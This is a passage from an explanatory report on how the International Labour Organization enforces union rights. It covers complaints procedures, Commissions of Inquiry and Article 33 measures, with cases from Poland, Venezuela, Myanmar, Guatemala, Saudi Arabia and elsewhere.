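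Other factors besides the Committee's criticism could also have moved the Philippine government to act. The country had changed presidents in 2022, a year before the first of these hearings, and a high-level tripartite ILO mission visited in 2023. The government also had a trade reason to act, because the EU ties its trade preferences for the Philippines to the fundamental Conventions. Radar suggested that a place on the short list could put off European investors.

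Some of this outside pressure may draw on the ILO's work. Menashe (2026), in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters*, finds that many ways of enforcing labour rights outside the ILO increasingly rely on its standards and supervision.

It is too early to judge Executive Order 97, and no independent count shows that organizing a union in the Philippines has become safer. The country's return to the short list does not by itself mean that it went backwards after 2025, since the Committee was examining a different Convention, No. 98, and according to CTUHR was reviewing the country under it for the first time. The hearings kept the subject on the government's agenda and may have added to the pressure behind the order.

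## Complaints by unions and employers, including against states that never ratified

A union or an employers' association can start a case in one of two ways, without waiting for the Conference Committee to pick its country.

| | Representation under Article 24 | Case before the Committee on Freedom of Association |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any Convention | Union rights and collective bargaining |
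| Which states | Only those that have ratified the Convention | Every ILO member |
| Who can file | An association of employers or workers | An organization of employers or workers, or a government |
| Who examines it | Three Governing Body members, one from each group | Eighteen members, six from each group |
| Who follows up | The Committee of Experts | The Committee of Experts if the state has ratified, otherwise the Director-General through reminders |

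### Representations under Article 24

The Governing Body first decides whether a representation is receivable, mainly by checking that it comes from a genuine association, names a ratified Convention and explains how the state is failing to apply it. Three members then study the written submissions and report to the Governing Body, which adopts conclusions and decides whether to publish the representation.

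When a representation concerns union rights, the Governing Body can refer it to the Committee on Freedom of Association instead. According to the ILO's *411th Report of the Committee on Freedom of Association* (2025), that Committee was still waiting in June 2025 for full replies on nine representations, including five against Chile and two from 2021 against Argentina. A separate committee examined a representation against Costa Rica over Conventions Nos 87 and 98 and a Convention on workers' representatives.

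On both routes, the parties can first try conciliation in their own country. In a union-rights case, this suspends the Committee's examination for up to six months. Conciliation does not always work. Unions representing cabin crew in Serbia agreed to it in 2024, but by April 2025 they had asked the Committee to resume its examination.

### A filter that became the main procedure

In January 1950, after negotiations with the UN's Economic and Social Council, the Governing Body set up a Fact-Finding and Conciliation Commission of independent people to investigate alleged violations of union rights. In November 1951 the Governing Body created the Committee on Freedom of Association only to screen the complaints, according to the ILO's *Compendium of rules applicable to the Governing Body* (2021). The Committee now handles most complaints itself, and the Commission is for allegations of serious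 violations, as the International Court of Justice noted.

The Commission normally needs the consent of the government it would investigate, and a government that has crushed its unions has little reason to give it. If a government refuses, or does not answer within four months, the Committee can only suggest other action to the Governing Body. The Committee can also make its own findings without consent, which left the Commission with less to do. The Commission has produced six reports, according to a union guide, *How can unions file a complaint with the Committee*. One, in 1975, was on Chile, and another was on South Africa, which was then outside the ILO.

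### Filing a union-rights case

A national organization can file a complaint if it has a direct interest in the matter. An international organization can file if it has consultative status with the ILO or if the matter directly affects its affiliates. Individual victims cannot file, so a worker whom no organization will support has no access to the procedure, according to *Complaints Regarding Freedom of Association*, a guide from the human rights federation FIDH.

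The complaint must be written, signed and supported by as much evidence of specific violations as possible. The complainant has a month to add supporting material. The Office then sends the file to the government for its reply.

Several of the Committee's rules stop a government from blocking a case. The Committee accepts complaints from unions that the government has dissolved or never recognized, and from leaders who have fled abroad. A complainant need not go to the national courts first, although the Committee may wait for a judgment if the court is independent and the delay would not harm the union's case. If a complainant withdraws, the Committee decides whether the withdrawal was voluntary, because governments have sometimes threatened complainants. A government cannot end a case by calling it a criminal matter, because the Committee decides whether the facts concern crime or union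 rights.

Other rules protect governments. The Committee examines specific allegations and does not judge the general state of unions in a country. It can drop a complaint that is too vague, lacks evidence or is purely political, but it will examine a politically motivated one if union rights are really at stake. Members serve in a personal capacity, and a member who is a national of the accused state leaves the room and does not receive the documents. The Committee tries to decide unanimously, so employer members normally have to accept a finding against a government or a company.

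In each case, the Committee examines whether the government has ensured the free exercise of union rights on its territory, even if a private employer did the harm. The Committee can also comment on a bill before it becomes law, when the government can still change it easily. It sends its recommendations to the Governing Body for approval.

### Consent and the duties of membership

The ILO justifies examining states that never ratified Conventions Nos 87 and 98 on the ground that every member accepts the ILO Constitution when it joins. The Constitution's preamble lists recognition of freedom of association among the means of improving working conditions, and a declaration that forms part of the Constitution calls that freedom essential to progress. The ILO concludes that union rights in member states are no longer a purely domestic matter and that examining them is not interference.

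The Fact-Finding and Conciliation Commission went further in its 1975 report on Chile, which had not then ratified either Convention. It held that the principles of freedom of association "have become customary rules above the Conventions". Customary rules bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The 1998 Declaration described the duty more modestly, as "an obligation arising from the very fact of membership" to respect, promote and realize the principles behind the fundamental Conventions. Human Rights Watch applied this passage to the United States.

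The objection is that this bypasses a state's refusal to ratify. The Committee's mandate is to decide whether law and practice comply with the principles "laid down in the relevant Conventions", so in effect it judges a state by texts the state has declined to accept. The United States deliberately chose not to ratify. The HR Policy Association, which represents large employers, explained in 2011 that the country feared its courts would read the treaties as overturning long-standing labour law, such as the rule that keeps supervisors out of bargaining units.

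The association also wrote that, in the Committee's view, joining the ILO binds a state to Conventions Nos 87 and 98 themselves. The ILO's rule is narrower and covers only principles. A state that has not ratified the two Conventions owes no regular Article 22 reports on them, and nobody can bring an Article 24 representation or an Article 26 complaint against it over them. Its courts do not have to apply the Committee's findings, as the association acknowledged for the United States. So the ILO can reply that the state consented to the principles when it joined, and that the Committee asks it only for an answer and some explanation.

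This reply is strong when a government bans independent unions or jails their leaders, since it is hard to see what recognizing freedom of association could mean if it allowed that. It is weaker on detailed questions that the Constitution doesn't address, such as whether a state may deny collective bargaining to its own employees or whether a company may replace strikers. The Committee has answered these questions case by case, and the states that did not ratify the Conventions never voted on most of its answers.

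The most doubtful claim is that the Committee has shaped customary international law. Some essays in a collection on its first seventy years, presented by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024), credit it with an important impact there. But custom depends on what states do and accept as law. The United States, China and India have all declined to ratify Conventions Nos 87 and 98, which makes general acceptance of any detailed rule hard to show.

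### North Carolina's ban on bargaining

A North Carolina statute, section 95-98, prohibits collective bargaining by public employees. The United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers of America (UE), which organizes some of those employees, filed a complaint about the ban with the Committee. It could not use Article 24 because the United States had not ratified the relevant conventions.

In 2007 the Committee found against the ban. Its recommendation, reproduced in a Federalist Society publication, called for a process involving the state and local administrations and the public employees' unions, with technical help from the Office if wanted. It also called for steps to bring the state's legislation into line, in particular by repealing section 95-98, and asked the government to keep the Committee informed. Harvard Law School's *UN Agency Finds U.S. Failure to Protect Freedom of Collective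 Bargaining* reported the UE's public statement that the ILO had called for repeal and had found that the United States had failed to meet its obligations.

The federal government answers to the ILO for the United States, but the statute was North Carolina's, and the state's legislators had no direct dealings with the ILO. Follow-up was also limited by design. Had the United States ratified, the Committee would normally have passed the case to the Committee of Experts, which could have kept raising it. For a non-ratifying state, the Director-General sends periodic reminders and the Committee reports on the matter from time to time. North Carolina still had its ban in 2025, so the UE had not won the change it asked for, though it could use the finding in its campaign.

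American unions kept using the procedure. On 25 October 2007 their largest federation, the AFL-CIO, filed a complaint about decisions by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union rights in most private companies. In 2011 the Committee found against the United States in a case about New York's ban on strikes by public employees.

The gap between the Committee's principles and American law is probably widest on strikes. According to OnLabor's *From Pinkertons to Tech Bros*, the Committee has consistently held that hiring workers to break a strike is a serious violation of freedom of association, unless the strike is in a service that is essential in the strict sense. American law lets private employers replace strikers permanently, and the replacements can vote on whether to remove the union, according to an ITUC country profile.

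By July 1993 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to prohibit the permanent replacement of strikers, and the Senate was considering it, according to Ferrara's *Upsetting the Balance of U.S. Labor Law* (1993), which opposed the bill. The bill never became law. Truthout's *A Global Day of Action in Support of the Right to Strike* (2015) attributes a collapse in American strikes to permanent replacement and reports only 11 stoppages of 1,000 or more workers in 2014. But union membership had also fallen for decades, so replacement can't account for the whole decline in strikes.

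### Deliveroo's riders in Britain

The Committee also hears cases against states that have ratified both Conventions, such as the United Kingdom. The IWGB, a British union, applied to bargain collectively for Deliveroo's food delivery riders. The body that decides such applications rejected it, and the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the union's appeal in 2023. The judges held that the riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so its protection of trade-union activity did not cover them, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary*.

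The Committee on Freedom of Association has since had a case about that ruling, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq by lawyers who acted in the litigation. A union in this position has good reason to complain to the Committee, because Convention No. 87 gives the right to organize to workers "without distinction whatsoever" and its text does not mention an employment relationship. The Committee cannot reverse the judgment, but it can ask the government to change the law. Because the United Kingdom has ratified the convention, the Committee of Experts can keep asking.

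### The backlog and what a closed case means

The Committee has examined more than 3,300 cases since 1951, according to FIDH. It numbers cases in sequence and had reached 3498 by June 2025, an average of just under 50 new complaints a year.

Some cases take many years. At its three-day session in June 2025, the Committee had 96 cases before it and examined 17, the ILO reported. Only two of the 17 ended in definitive reports. In three, the Committee asked the government to keep it informed, and in the other 12 it reached interim conclusions because it needed more information. One of the interim cases dates from 2006 and is against Iran, which has ratified neither Convention. Two joined cases against Japan and one that employers' organizations brought against Venezuela have lower case numbers, so they are older still.

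Governments cause part of the delay. In 42 of the pending cases, the Committee was waiting for all or part of a government's reply. If a government stays silent, the Committee sends an urgent appeal and can then examine the case without the reply. It had reached that stage in ten cases, including ones against Haiti, Afghanistan and Malaysia. If a government refuses to cooperate, the rules also allow the chair to approach its representatives in person and, in exceptional cases, allow the ILO to publicize the allegations more widely. In another 30 cases, the governments had replied but the Committee had not yet examined the substance.

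The Committee does give priority to cases that involve life or personal freedom, a state of emergency, the dissolution of an organization or a threat to a whole union movement. In June 2025 it drew the Governing Body's special attention on these grounds to cases against seven countries, including China, Guatemala and Myanmar. The Iranian case was also among them, so priority evidently does not guarantee speed.

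The number of closed cases is a poor measure of success. The Committee closed seven of the eight cases in the follow-up part of the June 2025 report, but closing a case means that it sees no need for further examination. A definitive report can still leave recommendations for the government to carry out at home. A complaint may also end in a settlement. In April 2025 the Colombian government sent the Committee an agreement under which a union of cosmetics workers withdrew its complaint, and the Committee closed that case too. Other cases can stay open for years after a government has released the prisoners they were mainly about, because the law it used to jail them is still in force. Judging how often the procedure works would require comparing each recommendation with what the government did next, and asking whether the union at home thinks the matter is settled.

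## Complaints under Article 26 and Commissions of Inquiry

A complaint under Article 26 of the ILO Constitution can lead to a Commission of Inquiry, the most thorough investigation the ILO can make. Most complaints do not lead to one. FIDH's *Comparing the ILO Mechanisms* counts around 35 complaints and 14 Commissions, and the Governing Body has since set up a fifteenth, on Nicaragua.

### Who may complain

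Only the Governing Body, a Conference delegate or a state that has ratified the same Convention can start an Article 26 case, so a union that wants one needs a delegate to file it.

States were the first to use the procedure successfully. In 1961 Ghana complained about forced labour in Portugal's African colonies. The same year Portugal "counter-attacked", in the words of the Portuguese research centre OBSERVARE (2025), with a complaint about forced labour in Liberia. Every later Commission arose from delegates' complaints or the Governing Body's own decision. A government that accuses another invites an accusation in return, a risk that is smaller for union and employer delegates.

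### How the Governing Body decides

The Governing Body checks that the accused state has ratified the Conventions named in the complaint. In November 2025 it accepted a complaint against Saudi Arabia on three Conventions and rejected it on two that the country had not ratified, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). The Governing Body then usually asks the government for comments. If the reply is unsatisfactory or never comes, it may appoint a Commission of Inquiry.

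The Constitution does not oblige the Governing Body to appoint a Commission of Inquiry. It sets no deadline and no test of how serious a breach must be, so the Governing Body can postpone a decision for years. The accused government may take part in the discussions even if it has no seat on the Governing Body.

### Evidence without a right of entry

A Commission normally has three independent members and sets its own procedure. It can invite written statements from the government, the complainants and other states, and hear witnesses, usually in Geneva. It can visit the country only if the government agrees.

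Portugal let the first Commission visit its African territories. The Commission completed its report on 21 February 1962, and the ILO published it as *Complaint by the Government of Ghana* (1962). Poland later refused entry to another Commission. A refusal does not stop an inquiry, but it makes the Commission depend more on exiles, foreign unions and documents. The government can then dismiss the report as one-sided, although its own refusal is partly responsible for the imbalance.

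### Three months to answer

A Commission can set deadlines for the steps it recommends, and the ILO publishes the Commission's report. A government that rejects the recommendations must tell the Director-General within three months whether it will go to the International Court of Justice. The Court can confirm, change or reverse the findings and recommendations, and its decision is final.

No government has taken a Commission's report to the International Court of Justice. A government that expected to lose there would end up with a final judgment against it, whereas it can go on disputing a Commission's recommendations. The three-month deadline applies only to the government's reply to the report. Carrying out the recommendations can take decades, and a government that says it has done so may ask for a new Commission to verify this.

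### The fifteen Commissions

| State examined | Report | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1962 | Forced labour in African colonies | Accepted that reforms were genuine and asked for more |
| Liberia | 1963 | Forced labour | Liberia changed its law during the case |
| Greece | 1971 | Union rights | Found violations; the military regime fell in 1974 |
| Chile | 1975 | Working hours, discrimination | Found violations; the dictatorship lasted until 1990 |
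| Dominican Republic and Haiti | 1983 | Haitian cane cutters | Found forced labour on Dominican plantations |
| Poland | 1984 | Union rights | Poland gave notice to leave the ILO, then stayed |
| West Germany | 1987 | Political bans in public service | Majority found the bans too broad; government disagreed |
| Nicaragua | 1991 | Union rights, consultation | The government examined lost power in 1990 |
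| Romania | 1991 | Discrimination | The dictatorship fell before the report |
| Myanmar | 1998 | Forced labour | Article 33 measures in 2000 |
| Belarus | 2004 | Union rights | Article 33 measures in 2023 |
| Zimbabwe | 2009 | Union rights | Found systematic violations; government accepted the recommendations |
| Venezuela | 2019 | Union rights, minimum wages, consultation | Government rejected the recommendations; talks continue |
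| Myanmar | 2023 | Forced labour, union rights | Article 33 measures in 2025 |
| Nicaragua | None yet | Union rights, discrimination, consultation | Work approved in spring 2026 |

In Greece, Chile, Poland, Romania and the first Nicaraguan case, the government under examination later lost power, in some cases before the report came out. Any improvement after that may be due more to the change of government than to the Commission. These cases include Poland, which people most often cite as a success.

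### Poland

In August 1980 strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard based their demands on ILO Conventions, according to Genève internationale's *Supporting Solidarity's fight for workers' rights*. Poland had ratified Convention No. 87 in 1957, so the strikers were asking for what the government had already promised. They founded Solidarity, the first independent union in the Eastern bloc. Its leader, Lech Wałęsa, attended the Conference in June 1981. That December the government declared martial law, suspended Solidarity and detained or dismissed many of its leaders.

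The Committee on Freedom of Association took up the case, and delegates filed an Article 26 complaint at the 1982 Conference. The government did not answer the Committee's questions about dismissed workers, prison sentences for union activity, the trials of Solidarity's leaders and advisers, or the ill-treatment of detainees. The Committee therefore recommended a Commission of Inquiry. On 27 May 1983 the Governing Body approved one by 44 votes to 6, with 6 abstentions. Employers and workers hold only 28 seats, so at least 16 governments must have voted in favour.

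The Christian Science Monitor's *Poles boycott meeting of UN labor organization* (1983) reported that Poland called this interference in its domestic affairs, boycotted the Conference that June and threatened to leave the ILO. Poland also barred the Commission from the country, so the members collected evidence in the West, according to the Monitor's *News In Brief*. Their 1984 report found grave violations of Conventions Nos 87 and 98.

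The Governing Body took note of the report on 16 November 1984. The next day Poland gave notice that it was leaving the ILO. The Polish state news agency said the country would return only if the ILO declared the report void, which the ILO never did. The notice period was two years. Poland postponed its departure and withdrew the notice in 1987, so it never left.

In April 1989 Solidarity regained its legal status after talks between the government and the opposition. Practice changed as clearly as the law, and the evidence did not depend on a ministry's figures, because Solidarity's candidates won almost every parliamentary seat they were allowed to contest that June. Wałęsa became president in 1990, and Poles have been free to form independent unions ever since.

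The Commission's contribution is much harder to judge. Genève internationale's *Mr. Lech Walesa at the 67th session of the International Labour Conference* credits pressure from the ILO and numerous countries and organizations. Poland also had heavy foreign debts and a wave of strikes in 1988, and the Soviet Union had become less willing to keep Eastern European governments in power by force. Solidarity returned five years after the report and within a year of those strikes, so the strikes look like the more immediate cause.

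The UN Commission on Human Rights had also requested a report on Poland in March 1982, by 19 votes to 13 with 10 abstentions, according to its *Report on the situation in Poland* (1984). The ILO's margin was much wider, probably in part because employers and workers voted there too, while only governments voted in the Commission.

The Commission's most plausible contribution was making it harder for the government to present the ban on Solidarity as an ordinary domestic matter. Poland stayed in the ILO without getting the report annulled, which also suggests that it valued membership. But by 1987 Poland had joined the International Monetary Fund and released most political prisoners, so it was also repairing its relations with the West for other reasons.

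### Venezuela

At the June 2015 Conference, 33 employers' delegates filed a complaint accusing Venezuela's government of breaking Conventions No. 87, No. 26 (on setting minimum wages) and No. 144 (on consulting employers and workers). They alleged attacks, harassment and a campaign to discredit Fedecámaras, the main business federation, according to Blueprint's *ILO constitutes panel on allegation against Venezuela*.

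The Governing Body spent almost three years trying to settle the complaint against Venezuela. It wanted the government, employers, workers and the ILO to discuss the complaint at a round table, but this never happened. In November 2017 it recommended a high-level mission, which did not go ahead because the government objected to the agenda. *ILO Launches Inquiry Into Rights Violations in Venezuela*, from the American employers' organization USCIB, gives these failures as the reasons for the Commission of Inquiry, which the Governing Body set up in March 2018.

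In its 2019 report the Commission found violations of all three Conventions. It called for an end to the harassment of Fedecámaras and of unions that did not support the government, and for structured talks on the issues in the complaint. The government rejected the recommendations and did not take the case to the Court. In March 2022 the Governing Body again discussed the government's failure to carry them out, according to an ILO statement republished by Progressive Voice, a Myanmar rights group.

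Talks began anyway in a Social Dialogue Forum, which first met in 2022 with ILO support, and the government later agreed to a plan of action. But in November 2025 the Governing Body deplored the lack of progress, expressed deep concern about setbacks, and urged the government to convene the Forum's fifth session. In a statement published by the EEAS, the EU regretted that Venezuela still disagreed with the Governing Body's decisions of November 2024 and March 2025.

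On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Venezuela and seized President Nicolás Maduro, and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. The authorities released several union leaders between January and March. On 13 April the government launched a national dialogue table with employers and unions, and the Forum held its fifth session with the ILO taking part. According to the state radio report *Venezuela presenta ante la OIT avances en acuerdos* (Flores, 2026), the labour minister presented these steps to the Governing Body in November and repeated an offer to receive a tripartite ILO mission in February 2027.

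The government has not yet shown that any of this has changed the law. *Venezuela Weighs Labor Proposals as Workers Demand Real Wage Recovery* (2026), published by Orinoco Tribune, an outlet sympathetic to the government, describes an October meeting that discussed legal proposals but confirmed no measure. Fedecámaras took part, which is a real change in the position of an organization the government had attacked for years.

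Gains for workers are harder to find. According to Orinoco Tribune, the minimum wage has been 130 bolívares a month, now worth about 15 US cents, since March 2022. In May the government raised the minimum income of public employees to the equivalent of $240 a month, but this consists of a $200 bonus and a $40 food allowance, neither of which counts towards holiday or severance pay. The government reports on its own progress, so the mission planned for February 2027 would be a useful outside check.

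The change of president is the most obvious explanation for the events of 2026, since the government had made little progress the year before. The Commission may still have influenced what the talks covered, because its recommendations and the plan of action already existed and the Governing Body was still asking the government to follow the agreed method for setting wages.

The talks could also produce results that some workers dislike. Fedecámaras wants to change how severance pay is calculated, and supporters of the 2012 labour law fear that "consensus" will mean weaker protection. The ILO can require the government to consult both sides, but that does not guarantee a higher wage. The new arrangements are less than a year old, so nobody knows yet whether they will last.

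### Why most complaints never reach a Commission

The Governing Body often uses the possibility of a Commission to bargain with a government. If the government accepts a plan, reports on it and lets the ILO help, the Governing Body tends to postpone deciding whether to appoint a Commission. This gives the government a reason to keep negotiating, but the violations may continue in the meantime.

A complaint against Bangladesh has been pending since 2019, when workers' delegates objected to its record on labour inspection and union rights. The government adopted a road map of reforms. In March–April 2026 the Governing Body noted progress, including an ordinance amending the Labour Act that employers and unions had helped shape, and urged the government to carry out the rest of the road map on time. It asked for another report in March 2027 and put off any decision on a Commission of Inquiry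 until at least then. The ordinance changed the law, but it is not evidence that workers can now join a union without losing their jobs.

Guatemala's case lasted 14 years. Workers' delegates complained in 2012 about murders, threats and dismissals of unionists, and about obstacles to registering unions. The government adopted a road map in 2013 and reached an agreement with employers and unions in 2017, and the Governing Body closed the complaint in 2018. The settlement had evidently not solved the problem, and the case reopened in 2023, this time also covering collective bargaining.

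The Governing Body closed the Guatemala complaint again on 16 November 2026, by consensus, according to Infobae's *La queja laboral que Guatemala enfrentó durante 14 años ante la OIT* (2026). Guatemala must send annual reports until 2029, and employers, workers and officials will take part in the follow-up with ILO help. The workers' group accepted the closure, which is better evidence of progress than the government's claims. But according to Prensa Libre's *OIT pone fin a queja laboral contra Guatemala después de 14 años*, the government attributed the closure largely to stronger labour inspection and dialogue, neither of which shows that unionists are safer or that the people who killed their colleagues have gone to prison.

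According to ABC Color's *Presidente de Guatemala dice que la OIT cerró queja contra su país* (2026), the labour minister, Miriam Roquel, said that a Commission would have kept Guatemalan products out of the EU and the United States. A Commission has no power to do that, and Infobae reports a milder warning of possible trade repercussions. She had reasons to exaggerate the danger her government had averted, but her comments suggest that governments worry about a Commission partly because of what their trading partners might do with its findings.

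In November 2025 the Governing Body found that a complaint against Chile about union rights, including those of public employees, was receivable. In March–April 2026 it closed the procedure, seeing no need for a special inquiry because the regular supervisory bodies had dealt with two earlier complaints of this kind. It sent the allegations about practice to the Committee on Freedom of Association. A country with working courts and independent unions is a poor candidate for a Commission, but the unions may now have to wait in the Committee's backlog.

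Saudi Arabia avoided a Commission by settling. Workers' delegates led by ITUC-Africa, the ITUC's African branch, filed the complaint in June 2025. They described migrant workers locked in homes, made to work 18 to 20 hours a day, beaten and denied wages. In January 2026 the government asked for the complaint to be dismissed, according to Amnesty International's March 2026 statement *Global*. At its March–April session the Governing Body instead encouraged further dialogue and deferred the case to November.

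The Governing Body had closed the complaint against Saudi Arabia by 17 November. The next day the parties signed a five-year framework for technical cooperation on recruitment, wages, access to justice and domestic workers, according to *Saudi Arabia agrees to five-year labour reforms* (Ahiuma-Young, 2026). Kunti (2026) had written days earlier in *Qatar bis repetita* that unions would drop the complaint in return, as they did with Qatar before the 2022 World Cup. Saudi Arabia will host the 2034 tournament.

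ITUC-Africa called the agreement a breakthrough but said it did too little to guarantee freedom of association or effective worker representation. Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia/UN* (2026) called the closure premature and "a blow for the millions of migrant workers". Amnesty has no vote in a tripartite body and could not block the deal. The unions that filed the complaint gained a role in the reforms, but they gave up much of their leverage before anyone could check whether employers were paying wages on time.

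The Governing Body escalated its response when Nicaragua's government wouldn't negotiate. The government did not answer the ILO's letters or requests for information, so in November 2024 the Governing Body decided to send a high-level mission, according to 100% Noticias' *Oposición nicaragüense celebra la decisión de la OIT*. In March 2025 it set up a Commission of Inquiry to examine union rights, discrimination and consultation, and in June it appointed members from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico.

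Even then, the investigation started slowly. In March–April 2026, a year after deciding to create the Commission, the Governing Body told it to start work without delay. It also approved pay of US$350 a day for the members and an estimated cost of $810,244, to come from available resources or a reserve for unforeseen spending. The ILO's budget was already under strain, so cost is another reason for the Governing Body to prefer a road map when a government is willing to accept one.

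## Article 33: Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023, Myanmar again in 2025

If a government does not carry out a Commission of Inquiry's recommendations in time, Article 33 of the ILO Constitution allows the Governing Body to recommend to the Conference "such action as it may deem wise and expedient to secure ...". The article lists no specific measures. Before 1946, a Commission could name economic measures that other members could then take against the defaulting state. No Commission ever sat under those rules, and the members dropped them in the 1946 revision.

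In practice, the Conference has used Article 33 to ask members to review their relations with a state and make sure those relations do not help it continue the violation. Each government, employer and union then decides what to do, if anything. Radio Free Asia's *UN labor watchdog to take action against Myanmar junta* (2024) reported that Article 33 can lead to economic sanctions and international legal proceedings. That is true only in that governments may impose sanctions themselves and cite the resolution as a reason.

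The Conference has used Article 33 three times, though many texts still give a lower number. Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025) reported that the ILO had applied it only once before 2025, which leaves out its use against Belarus in 2023.

### Myanmar and the first resolution

In June 1996, when Myanmar (also known as Burma) was under military rule, 25 worker delegates complained that it was breaking Convention No. 29, on forced labour. The government refused to admit the Commission of Inquiry, so its members interviewed refugees in Bangladesh, India and Thailand. Their 1998 report described soldiers and officials making civilians carry army supplies, build camps, grow food for the troops and work on roads and railways, usually without pay. Two colonial laws of 1907 let local officials requisition labour, so some of this forced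 labour was legal under Myanmar's own law.

The Commission recommended that Myanmar bring the two laws into line with the Convention by 1 May 1999, that the authorities, above all the army, stop imposing forced labour, and that the courts punish anyone who continued to impose it. On 14 May 1999, two weeks after the deadline, the government ordered officials not to use their powers under the 1907 laws, but it left the laws in force.

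The Conference responded that June by cutting Myanmar off from most ILO meetings and from all ILO aid except help in ending forced labour. A year later it adopted its first resolution under Article 33, by a recorded vote after a plenary debate, according to the ILO's *ILC 2000, 88th Session* (2000). The resolution asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar, and asked other international organizations to reconsider any cooperation that might abet forced labour. It also scheduled a special sitting on Myanmar at each Conference.

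The Conference gave Myanmar until the end of November 2000 to avoid these measures. In late October the government made it an offence for officials to requisition labour. The Governing Body did not think this was enough, and on 16 November it voted "overwhelmingly" to go ahead, according to a news item from the time on IndustriALL's website. Russia, China, Malaysia and India voted against. China and India are Myanmar's largest neighbours, so the states best placed to put economic pressure on it had opposed the measures.

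### A resident official and a complaint procedure

By July 2001 Myanmar had agreed to let an ILO high-level mission assess whether its new orders were having any effect, and the United Nations (2001) took note of the agreement. The mission toured the country that autumn. It found that the government had publicized the orders widely but that the army still used forced labour, and it recommended a permanent ILO presence. In March 2002 the government accepted an ILO liaison officer in Yangon.

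The officer's first years were difficult. In 2003 the ILO and the government agreed on a plan that included an independent facilitator to help victims seek redress, but the ILO shelved it after a mob attacked the convoy of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi that May. In 2005 a villager named Su Su Nway won the first successful prosecution of local officials for forced labour. Within the year a court jailed her for insulting officials. Others who complained faced charges of spreading false information.

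These prosecutions threatened the arrangement, since nobody would report forced labour if reporting it led to prison. The ILO began to consider taking the matter to the International Court of Justice. In February 2007 the government signed a further agreement in which it promised not to retaliate against people who complained. A resident of Myanmar could now bring a case to the liaison officer, who assessed it in confidence and, if it seemed to involve forced labour, passed it to a government working group to investigate. The government was to punish those responsible and tell the officer what it had done. The agreement was for a one-year trial, but both sides kept renewing it.

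Many of the complaints concerned boys whom the army had recruited under age, and the ILO secured the discharge of a good number of them. These discharges are the clearest practical results of the first Article 33 case, because they involved named people and an ILO official on the spot could check whether a boy had gone home.

The number of complaints is less useful as a measure of how common forced labour was, because it depended on how many people had heard of the procedure, trusted it and could get a message to Yangon. Villagers in the war zones along the borders, where the army relied most on forced porters, were probably the least able to complain. Complaints could therefore rise because people were less afraid, even if the army used about as much forced labour as before.

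The restrictions ended after a change of government. The generals held an election in 2010, which the main opposition party boycotted, and in 2011 handed power to a nominally civilian president, Thein Sein, himself a former general. His government passed a law that allowed independent unions. In 2012 it replaced the colonial laws with an act that made forced labour by officials a crime, and it agreed with the ILO on a strategy to eliminate forced labour by the end of 2015. In June 2012 the Conference lifted the aid and meeting restrictions of 1999 and suspended its request that members review their relations with Myanmar. It lifted the remaining measures in June 2013. The ILO continued monitoring, and EEAS's *ILO Governing Body 352nd Session* (2024) shows that the Governing Body was still following up the 2013 resolution eleven years later.

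### What governments and companies did about it

Few governments changed their policy towards Myanmar because of the 2000 resolution. Most of the sanctions people associate with Myanmar came earlier or had other causes. The EU did withdraw trade preferences over forced labour, but in March 1997, more than a year before the Commission reported. The United States banned new investment the same year over the repression of the democratic opposition. Its 2003 ban on imports from Myanmar followed the attack on Aung San Suu Kyi's convoy, and the EU tightened its sanctions in 2007 after soldiers crushed protests led by monks.

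The ILO had some influence on the American import ban, because the act that imposed it listed the Article 33 resolution among the reasons. Congress would very likely have acted anyway after the attack on the convoy. But the resolution gave the bill's supporters an official finding that governments, employers and unions had endorsed, which a campaign group's report could not provide.

Some companies left. After a campaign in Europe, the underwear maker Triumph International announced in January 2002 that it would close its factory. Others stayed, including the French oil company Total, which operated an offshore gas field. Gas sold to Thailand became Myanmar's largest export while the resolution was in force, so the government's income rose despite the damage to its reputation. The import ban mainly hit garment factories, and many of the people who lost their jobs were young women with no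 say in what the army did.

### Did the ILO end it, or did the generals?

The argument for the ILO is that it had access to Myanmar that others lacked. In the years after 2002, few outsiders could work on army abuses from inside the country. The government kept out the UN's human rights rapporteur for about four years from late 2003, and the Red Cross had to stop its prison visits. The ILO's liaison officer stayed. From 2007 a signed agreement let ordinary people accuse soldiers, and no embassy or sanctions regime offered anything similar.

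The dates support the ILO's claim to credit for the early legal changes. The government issued its first order two weeks after the Commission's deadline, and its second between the Article 33 resolution and the date its measures would take effect. Nothing else happening in October 2000 would explain a sudden ban on requisitioned labour. The government evidently cared enough about the measures to issue a decree to avoid them.

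The counterargument is that practice changed much later, as part of a political opening that the generals had planned themselves. In 2003 they announced a "road map" to what they called disciplined democracy. They then wrote a constitution that reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army, and held the 2010 election on their own terms. They had other reasons to want better relations with the West, including their growing dependence on China. The law that replaced the colonial acts came twelve years after the first Article 33 resolution, together with press freedoms, prisoner releases and other reforms on which the ILO had made no recommendation.

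The events of 2021 strongly support the second view. The army seized power again that February, and union leaders were soon in prison or in exile. The coup quickly brought back forced labour on a large scale, which should not have happened if the ILO's work had made the practice politically impossible in Myanmar. Even during the opening, forced labour had continued in conflict areas, especially in Rakhine State in the west.

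Pressure like the ILO's may be part of why the generals wanted to end Myanmar's isolation, but this is hard to test because the ILO's measures were a small part of that isolation and the least damaging. There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the generals decided when and how far to open the country, while the ILO shaped what the new government did about forced labour. The ILO had by then spent a decade working out what a ban should look like and how victims could report violations, and the new government adopted much of that. The ILO also got boys out of the army years before the opening, when no one else could.

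### Belarus: nineteen years from the Commission to Article 33

The Belarusian case concerns union rights under Conventions Nos 87 and 98. Worker delegates filed a complaint in 2000, and the Governing Body set up a Commission of Inquiry in 2003. The Commission reported in 2004 that the government had interfered in unions' elections and made it hard for independent unions to register. The main obstacle to registration was Decree No. 2, a 1999 presidential decree that required a union to have a legal address, which was hard to get from employers or landlords who feared the authorities.

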